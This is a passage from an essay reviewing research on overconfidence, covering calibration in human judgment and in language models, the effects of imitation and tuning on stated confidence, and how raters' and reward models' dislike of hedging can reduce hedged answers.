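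When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-option general knowledge questions and corrected for these two problems, the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared. They concluded that such studies give very little support to the idea that people process information in a biased way. They also doubted that such a bias could explain the pattern, because people who search their memories for evidence in favor of their answers would, oddly, have to start searching for evidence against them whenever a quiz is easy.

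Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something quite different by the word from what psychologists had set out to explain. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* also provides evidence of overprecision that doesn't depend on a probability scale. People estimated uncertain quantities when guessing too high was worse than guessing too low, or the reverse. Someone who knows she is unsure should shift her estimate well away from the worse mistake. People shifted theirs less than their knowledge warranted, which suggests that they were too certain and hadn't just made errors in reporting a number.

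### Miscalibration in a rational judge

If the quiz-taker above learned how often her impressions mislead her, she would say 82.5% when a question feels easy and 67.5% when it feels hard, and she would be perfectly calibrated at both levels. But her average confidence would be 71% on the hard questions, where she is right 60% of the time, and 79% on the easy ones, where she is right 90% of the time. The hard-easy effect would grow from 7.5 points to about 11, even though she would be making the best possible use of what she knows.

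In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asks when researchers can infer from poor calibration that people are irrational, meaning more confident than their evidence justifies. He imagines a woman who can read the exact bias of a coin from its markings. Each coin has between a 50% and a 100% chance of landing heads, and she predicts heads with exactly that confidence, which is the best anyone could do. Yet in simulated tests where 60% of her predictions came true, her average confidence was 72.7%, and where 90% came true, it was 77%. A test can go badly because it contains many nearly fair coins, which lower her confidence, or because of bad luck, which she can't foresee.

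Dorst also asked 200 people which of two large American cities had more residents. On the hard questions, their confidence averaged 75.1% and they got 45.2% right. On the easy ones, their confidence averaged 84.7% and they got 92.1% right. His simulation of a perfectly rational judge didn't reproduce these results, so people did fall short of perfect rationality, though by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest. Adding random error to the simulation brought it close to the real results.

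But people did worse on the hard questions than they would have by tossing a coin, and that simulation almost never produced scores that low. Dorst could produce such scores more easily by assuming that people's evidence about a whole topic can be misleading, as it would be for someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook. This version also fit well, but he applied it only after seeing the data. The assumption does describe the question about Rome and New York, where a sensible clue (Rome is warmer) points to the wrong answer.

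He extends the argument to overprecision. A 90% range amounts to two claims, each held with 95% confidence, that the true value isn't below the range and that it isn't above it. If a test is so hard that only 75% of such claims are true, we should expect nearly half of the ranges to miss the true value. But this reasoning applies only to hard tests, and Moore and Healy found overprecision on easy quizzes too.

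A similar objection applies to overplacement. Mobius and colleagues' example of lucky drivers showed that unbiased people can think themselves better than average. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives a test for whether this explanation can account for a result. Suppose a share *x* of a group believe they each have at least a probability *q* of being in the top *y* of the group, where *y* is less than *q*. Rational people could produce this result if and only if *q* × *x* is no greater than *y*.

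If half of all drivers think they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30%, there need be no error, because half times one half is 0.25, which is below 0.30. In one well-known survey, however, 82.5% of American drivers placed themselves in the top 30%. If each of them meant at least an even chance, the product is 0.41, which is above that limit. Benoît and Dubra argued in 2011 that rational updating could explain the vast majority of findings that most people rate themselves above average. But the two experiments they later ran with Moore, both on easy quizzes, found overplacement that rational updating could not explain.

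If overconfidence means only that confidence exceeds accuracy, then a rational person can be overconfident. The objection matters more when choosing a remedy. The quiz-taker who says 90% when she should say 82.5% can correct her figures. After that, only better information about which questions are hard will reduce the remaining errors.

### Overlooking the ways to be wrong

*Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022) proposes that people are too certain because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. There may be too many to consider, so a person can be wrong without any reason to suspect it.

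Suppose someone expects a package on Friday. The only problem she thinks of is a delayed truck, which she gives a 5% chance, so she is 95% confident the package will arrive on time. She doesn't think of ten other problems, such as a wrong address or a public holiday, each with an independent 2% chance. The real probability is 0.95 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 78%. Each problem she missed was unlikely, but together they make her 17 percentage points overconfident.

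None of this requires a self-image or an audience. Michael and colleagues apply the idea to models, which may lack knowledge relevant to a question with nothing to indicate that it is missing. Sun and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question and may realize that she knows little Roman history. They argue that a model has no mechanism for detecting that there were other Roman figures it never learned about. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it is probably too strong, since Kumaran and colleagues found that at least one model forms a confidence signal containing more information than token probabilities do.

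Random errors go in both directions and can cancel out over a fair sample of questions. Overlooking ways to be wrong raises confidence, so it can explain why people and models are overconfident on average, but not why they are underconfident on easy questions. Both could well affect the same judgment. If people are overconfident partly because they overlook ways to be wrong, asking them to consider how they could be wrong should reduce their overconfidence.

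### Eleven models and a task with known odds

The study by Michael and colleagues, published in May 2026, is the fullest test of these ideas on models. It covers eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The researchers classed the other six as chat models: Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

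Overall confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely between question sets. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was 86% confident but got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, o3 was 76% confident but got 98% right. This looks like the hard-easy effect, but the logic and reading questions differ in more than difficulty. The researchers also discarded every question that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form, which left only 86 of the 230 logic problems.

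In the LifeEval task, only the difficulty changes. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25 and asks the model to guess his age at death. The model then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Government life tables give the true probability. On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

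This design avoids some of the problems that Juslin and colleagues describe. The researchers set the difficulty in advance and calculated the true probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample of right and wrong answers. The ends of the scale could still affect the results, because a model has far more room to err upward than downward when the true probability is 9.6%.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models:

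| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The two groups guessed ages about equally well, and both came close to the best possible score of 56.8%, but they differed in how well their confidence followed the odds. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly responded to difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by 10 points for every 10 points of difficulty. The groups overlapped somewhat, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence responded about as well as o3's.

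Some models may have memorized the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' written reasoning, and it found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and fewer than 1% of those from the two Claude reasoning models. Among answers with no sign of memorized values, those two models still gained just 1.8 and 2.6 points of overconfidence for each 10 points of difficulty, so memorization doesn't explain the whole advantage of reasoning models.

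Noise could explain the reasoning models' results on LifeEval, since these models, like the quiz-taker, showed a mild hard-easy effect and almost no overconfidence on average. It less easily explains the results of the chat models, which were about 14 points too confident over the full range of difficulty. Michael and colleagues also think noise is only part of the explanation, and add the neglect of unknown gaps in knowledge as another cause.

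On true-or-false trivia questions, noise should make models underconfident once they get more than about 75% right. Yet ten of the eleven models were overconfident, and nine of those ten got more than 75% right, so something other than noise must have raised their confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was 99% confident and 85% right.

### People and models on the same questions

Sun and colleagues, in a paper from May 2025, compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, all released by the end of 2024. They used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions unlikely to appear in training text. People got 66% right and were 70% confident. The models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 20 points (o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5). Stated confidence was similar across the models even though their accuracy varied widely.

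People and models looked most alike when they were certain. People who were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did about as well at that confidence. At lower confidence, people became slightly underconfident, while the models became more overconfident. People who rated their chances at 50% were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in confidence.

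Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran five studies between November 2023 and March 2025 (*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, 2025). In the first two, people and chatbots predicted the results of football games and the Oscars, and neither group was consistently better calibrated. In the last three, they also estimated their scores before and after the task. The table shows two of these three studies, one on recognizing hand-drawn sketches (2024) and one on trivia about an unnamed university (2025).

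| Respondent | Average score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches, out of 20** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **University trivia, out of 30** | | | |
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
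| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

People lowered their estimates after the task, while most of the models raised theirs. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognized about one of the twenty sketches but afterward estimated that it had recognized fourteen. This is the result to expect if its estimate neglected the possibility that it couldn't read the sketches at all.

Claude Haiku 3.5 lowered its estimates in both trivia studies, although Bittel wrote in Carnegie Mellon's news story, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that only the humans seemed able to adjust. Adjusting also didn't always make people's estimates more accurate. In one of those studies, people got 11.5 of 22 two-option questions right but lowered their estimate from 11.2 to 9.7, below the 11 expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its score on that quiz both before and after taking it.

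Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how a task feels, such as how easily answers come to mind, and that models have no such experience. Haiku's results don't fit this explanation neatly, and the researchers say it needs further study.

None of these comparisons separates all three forms of overconfidence. Moore's 2026 study of people and models was designed to separate them, but its page on the Social Science Prediction Platform has no results. The platform invited forecasts of the results, and forecasting was scheduled to close on November 30, 2026.

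### Whether similar curves have a similar cause

Michael and colleagues regard the hard-easy effect in models as a parallel with people that helps explain the effect's origin. But the effect will appear almost whenever confidence tracks difficulty imperfectly. A weather app that gave 75% confidence with every forecast would be overconfident when the weather was hard to predict and underconfident when it was easy, even though the app has no psychology and its confidence contains no random error. Claude Haiku 3 came close to giving the same confidence every time on LifeEval. The hard-easy effect alone therefore can't establish that noise is the cause, or that people and models share a cause.

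Repeating the questions is a better test for random error, which should change from one attempt to the next. When Sun and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five times, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time and the stated confidence was nearly identical. The errors in these models' confidence therefore mostly stayed the same when a question was repeated. Averaging several reports should cancel out random errors in people, but it would have corrected little of the error in these models.

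Another test is whether people and models are overconfident on the same questions. In the study by Cash and colleagues, they often were. People's overconfidence on each sketch correlated at 0.91 with ChatGPT's. The correlations with the four models were between 0.51 and 0.67 for the university trivia, but close to zero for the other trivia quiz. Even the 0.91 is weaker evidence than it seems, because people and models will both look overconfident on sketches that are hard for everyone, whatever the cause. Cash and colleagues warn that similar results need not come from similar processes.

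Models may also have information about difficulty that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that asking models for their confidence first, and then for the answer in a separate request, reduced overconfidence and made their confidence vary with difficulty more like people's does. Separating the requests shouldn't have helped if the models couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones.

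People and language models differ most clearly in how accuracy changes with confidence. Noise makes accuracy change less than confidence does, because some of the highest confidence figures are too high by chance and some of the lowest are too low. The people in Sun and colleagues' study fit this pattern, with accuracy falling by 27 points as confidence fell by 50. In GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which is the opposite of what noise produces. This would happen if the chance of being right varied from 50% to 100% while stated confidence varied only from 80% to 100%. A learned habit of giving high figures could confine confidence to such a narrow range, which noise does not do.

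## Learning to sound certain from human text

Language models may learn to give high confidence figures from their training text. In the imitation account of overconfidence, they sound certain because the people who wrote that text did.

Suppose the training text contains 100 answers to hard geography questions. Ninety say "definitely" and ten say "maybe", and both kinds are right 60% of the time. A model that learns this text perfectly will give "definitely" a 90% probability where the writers chose between the two words. That prediction is calibrated, since "definitely" comes next nine times out of ten. But when the model writes its own answers, about 90% of them will say "definitely", and if it knows as much geography as the writers did, only 60% of those will be right. The penalty in the first stage of training is a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions about the next word, not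 the truth of the claims. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, similarly argues that models learn how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right.

The account also assumes, plausibly, that written text shows more certainty than doubt. A travel writer who isn't sure whether Rome is farther north than New York will probably look it up or drop the sentence, so her doubt won't appear in the text. But none of the studies below counts assertions and doubts in training text, and the assumption can't hold for every kind of writing. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, mention an earlier proposal that online forums contain many exchanges in which the questions sound confident and the answers are often hedged. A model that copied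 forum answers should therefore hedge often.

### Copied overconfidence and copied wording

People who say that models imitate human confidence may mean that models copy human overconfidence. If writers who say they are 90% sure are right 75% of the time, the model learns to say it is 90% sure on the same kinds of questions, and ends up with a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

Models can also copy confident wording without tying it to whether their own answers are right. This can make a model overconfident even if the writers it learned from were not. For example, a geographer might write "certainly" only about things she gets right 95% of the time. A model that has learned her phrasing but only some of her geography could write "certainly" just as often and be right only 60% of the time.

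If models learned their overconfidence from human text, they should be about as overconfident as people, and their confidence should fall about as much on hard questions. But Sun and colleagues found that people were 4 points too confident and models 20 to 60 points. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* also found that models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did. These results make copying look unlikely as the main cause, but they don't rule it out, because people who write online may be more overconfident than people who take part in experiments.

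If models have copied only the wording of certainty, the confidence they express should easily diverge from their accuracy. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such result from earlier work, in which expressions of high certainty in a prompt lowered models' accuracy. Several other studies have changed how certain a model sounds and checked whether its accuracy changed too.

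### Round numbers, national habits and assigned roles

Rounding is the weakest sign of imitation. Michael and colleagues found that chat models mostly gave confidence figures in multiples of 5%, as people do, and the models probably got this habit from people. But rounding to the nearest 5% moves a figure by at most 2.5 percentage points, so it doesn't explain why models give 95% rather than 60%, which is just as round.

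Linguists have found that Japanese speakers tend to hedge, while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. Rathi and colleagues gave three models the same 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and asked them to include an expression of certainty or doubt in every answer. In every language, half the sample answers in the prompt expressed certainty and half expressed doubt. GPT-4o still used strong expressions, such as "I am 100% sure", in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think". Its accuracy ranged only from 76% to 81% across the five languages.

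GPT-4o's wording followed the habits of each language much more closely than its accuracy. When it used a strong expression of certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. The result doesn't show when the model learned these habits, because all three models had gone through later training, where example dialogues or raters in each language could also have taught the habits. More hedging doesn't necessarily help the reader, either. In a second experiment, bilingual participants were more likely to ignore an expression of doubt in Japanese than the same expression in English.

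*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimate their scores on science questions while playing experts or laymen. Their estimates were higher as experts and lower as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The models had evidently learned that experts sound sure of themselves.

Demographic roles had similar effects on Llama and Claude, which became underconfident in every such role. Both gave lower estimates when playing a woman than when playing a man, and higher ones when playing someone aged 25 to 54 than someone younger or older. GPT-4o's estimates barely changed. (The paper contradicts itself on whether playing an Asian person raised or lowered confidence.)

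These results show that a model's confidence can change a lot while its accuracy stays the same. They are weaker evidence about models that haven't been assigned a role, because the researchers told these models to imitate someone. A low estimate is also a sensible prediction of how a layman would do. The model failed to imitate the layman's accuracy, though, and answered the questions as well as usual.

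The same study's method of asking for confidence separately from the answers also suggests that having just given an answer raises confidence. Compared with estimates that the models gave right after answering ten questions, separate estimates cut ECE from 0.25 to 0.14 for Llama, from 0.39 to 0.14 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.13 for GPT-4o, averaged over nine combinations of subject and level. (The paper's own column of averages swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o.)

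The improvement came mostly on hard questions. On a set of obscure factual questions, GPT-4o was 87% confident and 31% right when it gave its answer and confidence together. When it gave the estimate separately, its estimate was 25% and it got 36% right. On easy subjects the separate estimate was sometimes too low, and for college biology it raised Llama's ECE from 0.05 to 0.17. There are at least two possible explanations, and the researchers tested neither. The model may be imitating human writing, where someone who gives a confidence figure after a finished answer has already decided to commit to that answer. Or, as the researchers suggest, producing an answer may crowd out the judgment of confidence, so the model falls back on a typical figure.

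### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

If models copy confident wording, the training examples that most influence their stated confidence should be about confidence rather than the subject of the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the most influential examples, working mainly with the OLMo models, whose training data is public.

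The model first answers a factual question and gives the probability that its answer is correct. A search engine then finds ten "content" training examples, which share words with the question and answer, and ten "confidence" examples, which share words with the request for confidence and the model's reply to it. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the content examples would mention Alcatraz, while the confidence examples might come from any text that uses the word "confidence".

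Finally, the researchers estimate how much each example influenced the confidence reply. For any piece of text, they can calculate how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make that text more probable. If a training example and the confidence reply call for changes in a similar direction, training on the example should have made the reply more likely. The influence score is the similarity between the two directions. Each question gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one content example and one confidence example, and over all the questions

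ratio = (pairs in which the content example scores higher) / (pairs in which the confidence example scores higher)

A ratio above 1 means that content examples had more influence. The table gives the results for about 4,800 questions from five question sets.

| Model | First-stage training text | Later training text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
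| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Content examples won about 44% of the pairs for OLMo2-13B, which fits the idea of copied wording, but about 59% for OLMo2-7B, which doesn't. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but one larger model and two smaller ones can't establish an effect of size. Later training with preference tuning and reinforcement learning raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others.

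Xia and colleagues acknowledge that influence estimates like theirs are noisy and sometimes predict poorly how the model would behave if it were retrained without a given example. Their search matches words rather than meanings, so it can miss relevant passages that are phrased differently, and a single example can be about both the subject and confidence. Which type of example appears more influential also depends on the statistic used. For OLMo2-13B, the single most influential example was usually about confidence, but content examples had higher average influence.

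In one of their checks, they left the model's confidence figure out of the calculation, and the ratios hardly changed (0.75 instead of 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, and 1.41 instead of 1.42 for OLMo2-7B). This raises a further doubt, because if the ratio is nearly the same with or without the figure, we can't learn much from it about why the model wrote 95% and not 60%. They instead take the result as a sign that the method is robust.

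A high ratio doesn't mean good calibration either. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of the tuned OLMo2-7B on TriviaQA, one of the question sets Xia and colleagues used, and found an ECE of 0.21. The model's ratio on that set was 1.45. Training text about a subject can evidently have the larger influence on a model's stated confidence and still leave it poorly calibrated.

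### Circuits that write high confidence

Another way to test for copied wording is to look inside the model while it produces its confidence rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two small tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the transcript with the correct one, asked for a new rating, and searched for the internal components responsible for the difference between the two ratings.

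The researchers found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that pushed the models toward high confidence figures. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one question set were also in the top ten on the two others. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 1% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high figures over low ones.

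In a control experiment, the researchers tried several replacements for Qwen's wrong answers and measured how far each lowered the model's preference for high figures. One of these wrong answers gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", when he was a politician.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high figures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
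| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

A wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as the right one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit produces confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

This is weaker support for imitation than it seems. A person who sincerely believed that Feilden was an architect would also lose confidence if someone changed her answer to "politician", and just as much if they changed it to "priest". The pattern fits a mistaken belief as well as it fits empty wording. The researchers had also searched only cases where the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, they found a different circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. So the models do have some components that raise confidence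 when the answer is correct.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the overconfidence circuit, which cut ECE on one question set from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. For Llama, replacing the components' activity with the same average on every question worked just as well. This replacement removes excess confidence but can't help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both models had already been tuned, so the study can't show whether the circuit came from predicting human text or from later training.

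### Evidence that the figures carry information

A study by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that a model's stated confidence is connected with its assessment of its answer and isn't only a turn of phrase. They found a confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B that explained 38% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while token probabilities explained 10%. They also checked that none of the answers contained words such as "maybe" or "probably", so the signal wasn't just a record of hedged phrasing. The pattern was similar in two other models, one of them a reasoning model.

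*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* links models' confidence to what they do. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, and later saw the same questions with an option to decline. Their earlier ratings helped predict which questions they would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities and difficulty. This was true even though the ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the ratings were only copied phrases, they shouldn't predict choices made in a separate request.

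The researchers also found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions, and shifted the model's activity along it. The share of questions the model declined fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. Some effect on declining was to be expected, because they had defined confidence by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining. The experiment also concerns token probabilities, so the link between stated confidence and declining remains a correlation.

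Together these two studies rule out the extreme version of the imitation account, at least for the models they cover. A milder version is still possible, in which the model has a signal that separates its better answers from its worse ones and has learned from human text which percentages to attach to it. Such a model may write 85% for answers that have a 50% chance of being right and 95% for answers that have an 80% chance. Its figures would be higher for the better answers, but still much too high.

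*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that five models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities for the same answers, and 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. In the worst cases, the model spread its probability over several answers and still reported high confidence.

### Before and after tuning

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, provide the most direct test of the imitation account. If imitation is enough to cause overconfidence, they should already be overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They measured token probabilities over the four options. They also asked the models for their confidence in each option, either by having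 them judge whether it was correct and using the probability of the word "true", or by having them state a percentage. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each measure, with tuned models in their normal chat format.

| Model | Answer probability, base | Answer probability, tuned | Probability of "true", base | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
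| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The answer probabilities and the stated percentages are not directly comparable, because they seem to cover different sets of options. For the percentages, the researchers had each model rate all four options in turn. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that gave 80% every time would have an ECE of 0.55. The paper describes the answer probabilities as covering all four options too, but its results suggest that they cover only the options the model chose. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right. If it were completely certain of every choice, its ECE would be 0.42 over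 the chosen options, which is what the paper reports, but only 0.21 over all four.

The probability of "true" and the stated percentage can be compared fairly because they cover the same options. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.04 for the probability of "true" and 0.52 for the stated percentage. Before any tuning, this model could judge the options well, but the percentages it wrote didn't reflect those judgments. The other five base models show the same difference, though it is smaller in some. This is about the best evidence that models copy expressions of confidence from human text, but it isn't decisive. Base models often follow instructions poorly, and they may not have treated the request for a percentage as a question about the given option. ECE also doesn't show whether the stated percentages were too high or too low.

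Imitation can't easily explain how much worse calibration gets after tuning. The ECE of answer probabilities rose from between 0.04 and 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.42, and the ECE of stated percentages rose by between 0.16 and 0.27. The tuning itself caused most of the increase for answer probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the tuned models without the chat format, ECE was already 13 points higher on average than in the base models. The chat format added about 3 more points, which they link to models' extra confidence in their own answers.

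The pattern also holds outside multiple choice. Tan and colleagues found that base models were better calibrated than their tuned versions on TriviaQA, where models write out their answers. When they had each base model score the tuned model's answers, ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. Base models weren't well calibrated on a harder set of questions, though, where the same method still left errors of 0.21 to 0.32.

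Researchers disagree about which part of tuning makes models overconfident. Models also learn to predict the text of example dialogues, so they could keep learning confidence by imitation at that stage, especially if the sample replies all have the assured tone of a helpful assistant. Tan and colleagues found that every later stage of training made OLMo2's calibration worse, including the one that uses dialogues. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base model and the dialogue-tuned version were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through preference tuning. Preference tuning rewards replies that raters like, so it can make a model more confident than any of the text it learned to imitate.

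The same paper reports that base models became underconfident on math problems when allowed to reason before answering. This is hard to explain if human text always teaches models to be too certain.

### Which human remedies have a target

If a model's confidence is copied wording, remedies that protect a person's self-image or reputation don't address its cause, but they might still change the percentages the model gives. In human writing, a sentence like "nobody will judge you" probably comes before an admission of doubt more often than before a boast, so a model could respond with a lower percentage for the same reason it does when playing a layman. The drop wouldn't be evidence that the model had been protecting its self-image or reputation. A useful test would be whether the percentage fell more on wrong answers than on right ones. If it fell equally on both, average overconfidence would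 shrink, but the percentages would be no better for telling which answers to doubt.

Someone who says "definitely" about things she gets right 60% of the time can look at her record and learn to say "probably". *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models in a similar way, using a score that is best when the percentage a model writes matches its chance of being right. An answer with a two-thirds chance of being right should get "67%", even if people usually write something else there.

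Developers can also change the examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used different methods to train versions of Qwen3 4B on the same data, which included questions about whether the model's own answers were right. Training it to predict good examples gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for reinforcement learning. The model had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the examples repaired calibration that was already poor. The tests used the same seven kinds of task as the training, and calibration may not carry over as well to unfamiliar ones.

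Training text has to express doubt where the particular model being trained is likely to be wrong. Adding more doubt overall wouldn't be enough. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese than in English without being much less accurate, and a model that learned from more hesitant writers could easily show a similar mismatch between hedging and accuracy. The sentence "I'm about 60% sure that New York is farther north" is a good example for a model that gets 60% of such questions right, but it would teach underconfidence to a model that gets nearly all of them right, so developers can't use one set of examples for every model.

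## Raters and reward models that mark down hedged answers

Suppose an assistant drafts two replies to the question about Rome and New York during preference tuning. One is "New York is farther north", and the other is "I'm not sure, but I think New York is farther north". Both are wrong, but the hedged reply warns the reader that it might be. If raters tend to pick the unhedged one, training will teach the assistant to leave the warning out.

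A slight bias against hedging among raters can grow when developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, and grow again when they tune the assistant to score well on that model.

### What raters choose

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that raters dislike hedging. They searched four public sets of preference data for expressions of certainty and doubt. Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the replies raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. In direct comparisons, hedged replies won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than replies that stressed certainty.

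Plain replies also beat those that stressed certainty, winning 9% more often. Raters apparently preferred "It's Nouakchott" to both "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" and "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott".

This preference can still make a model sound overconfident even if the model only stops hedging, because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that stressed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

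These comparisons don't show that raters chose badly. A hedge makes a right answer less useful, so even a rater who knew every answer would prefer the plain version whenever it was right. If most answers in the data were right, hedged replies would lose more often than they won even if raters were unbiased. Hedged replies may also have been worse in other ways, since their writers may have known less.

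*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides better evidence of a bias. The researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

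Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that answers may seem more assertive because they are better. Their results on errors suggest that a hedged answer might get a lower rating either because raters dislike hedges or because an assertive tone stops them from noticing mistakes. Giving raters the correct answer should help them catch mistakes, but it might not change a dislike of hedges.

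### How a slight preference grows

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores, written *r*, so that the difference between two of them predicts how often raters choose one reply over the other:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. Suppose hedged answers win 46% of comparisons with otherwise identical plain answers, roughly the preference that Zhou and colleagues found. The plain answers must then score higher by ln(54/46), or about 0.16.

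Developers next tune the assistant to raise its average score. They also penalize it for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model, because an assistant that only chases the score may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this trade-off. In the more common notation, the tuned model's probability of a reply is proportional to

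π_ref(reply) × exp(r(reply)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability of the same reply and β is the strength of the penalty. The odds of hedging therefore fall by a factor of exp(0.16/β). The table shows what happens to a model that hedged 30% of its answers before tuning.

| Penalty strength β | Odds of hedging fall by a factor of | Share of answers hedged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 27% |
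| 0.2 | 2.2 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 8% |
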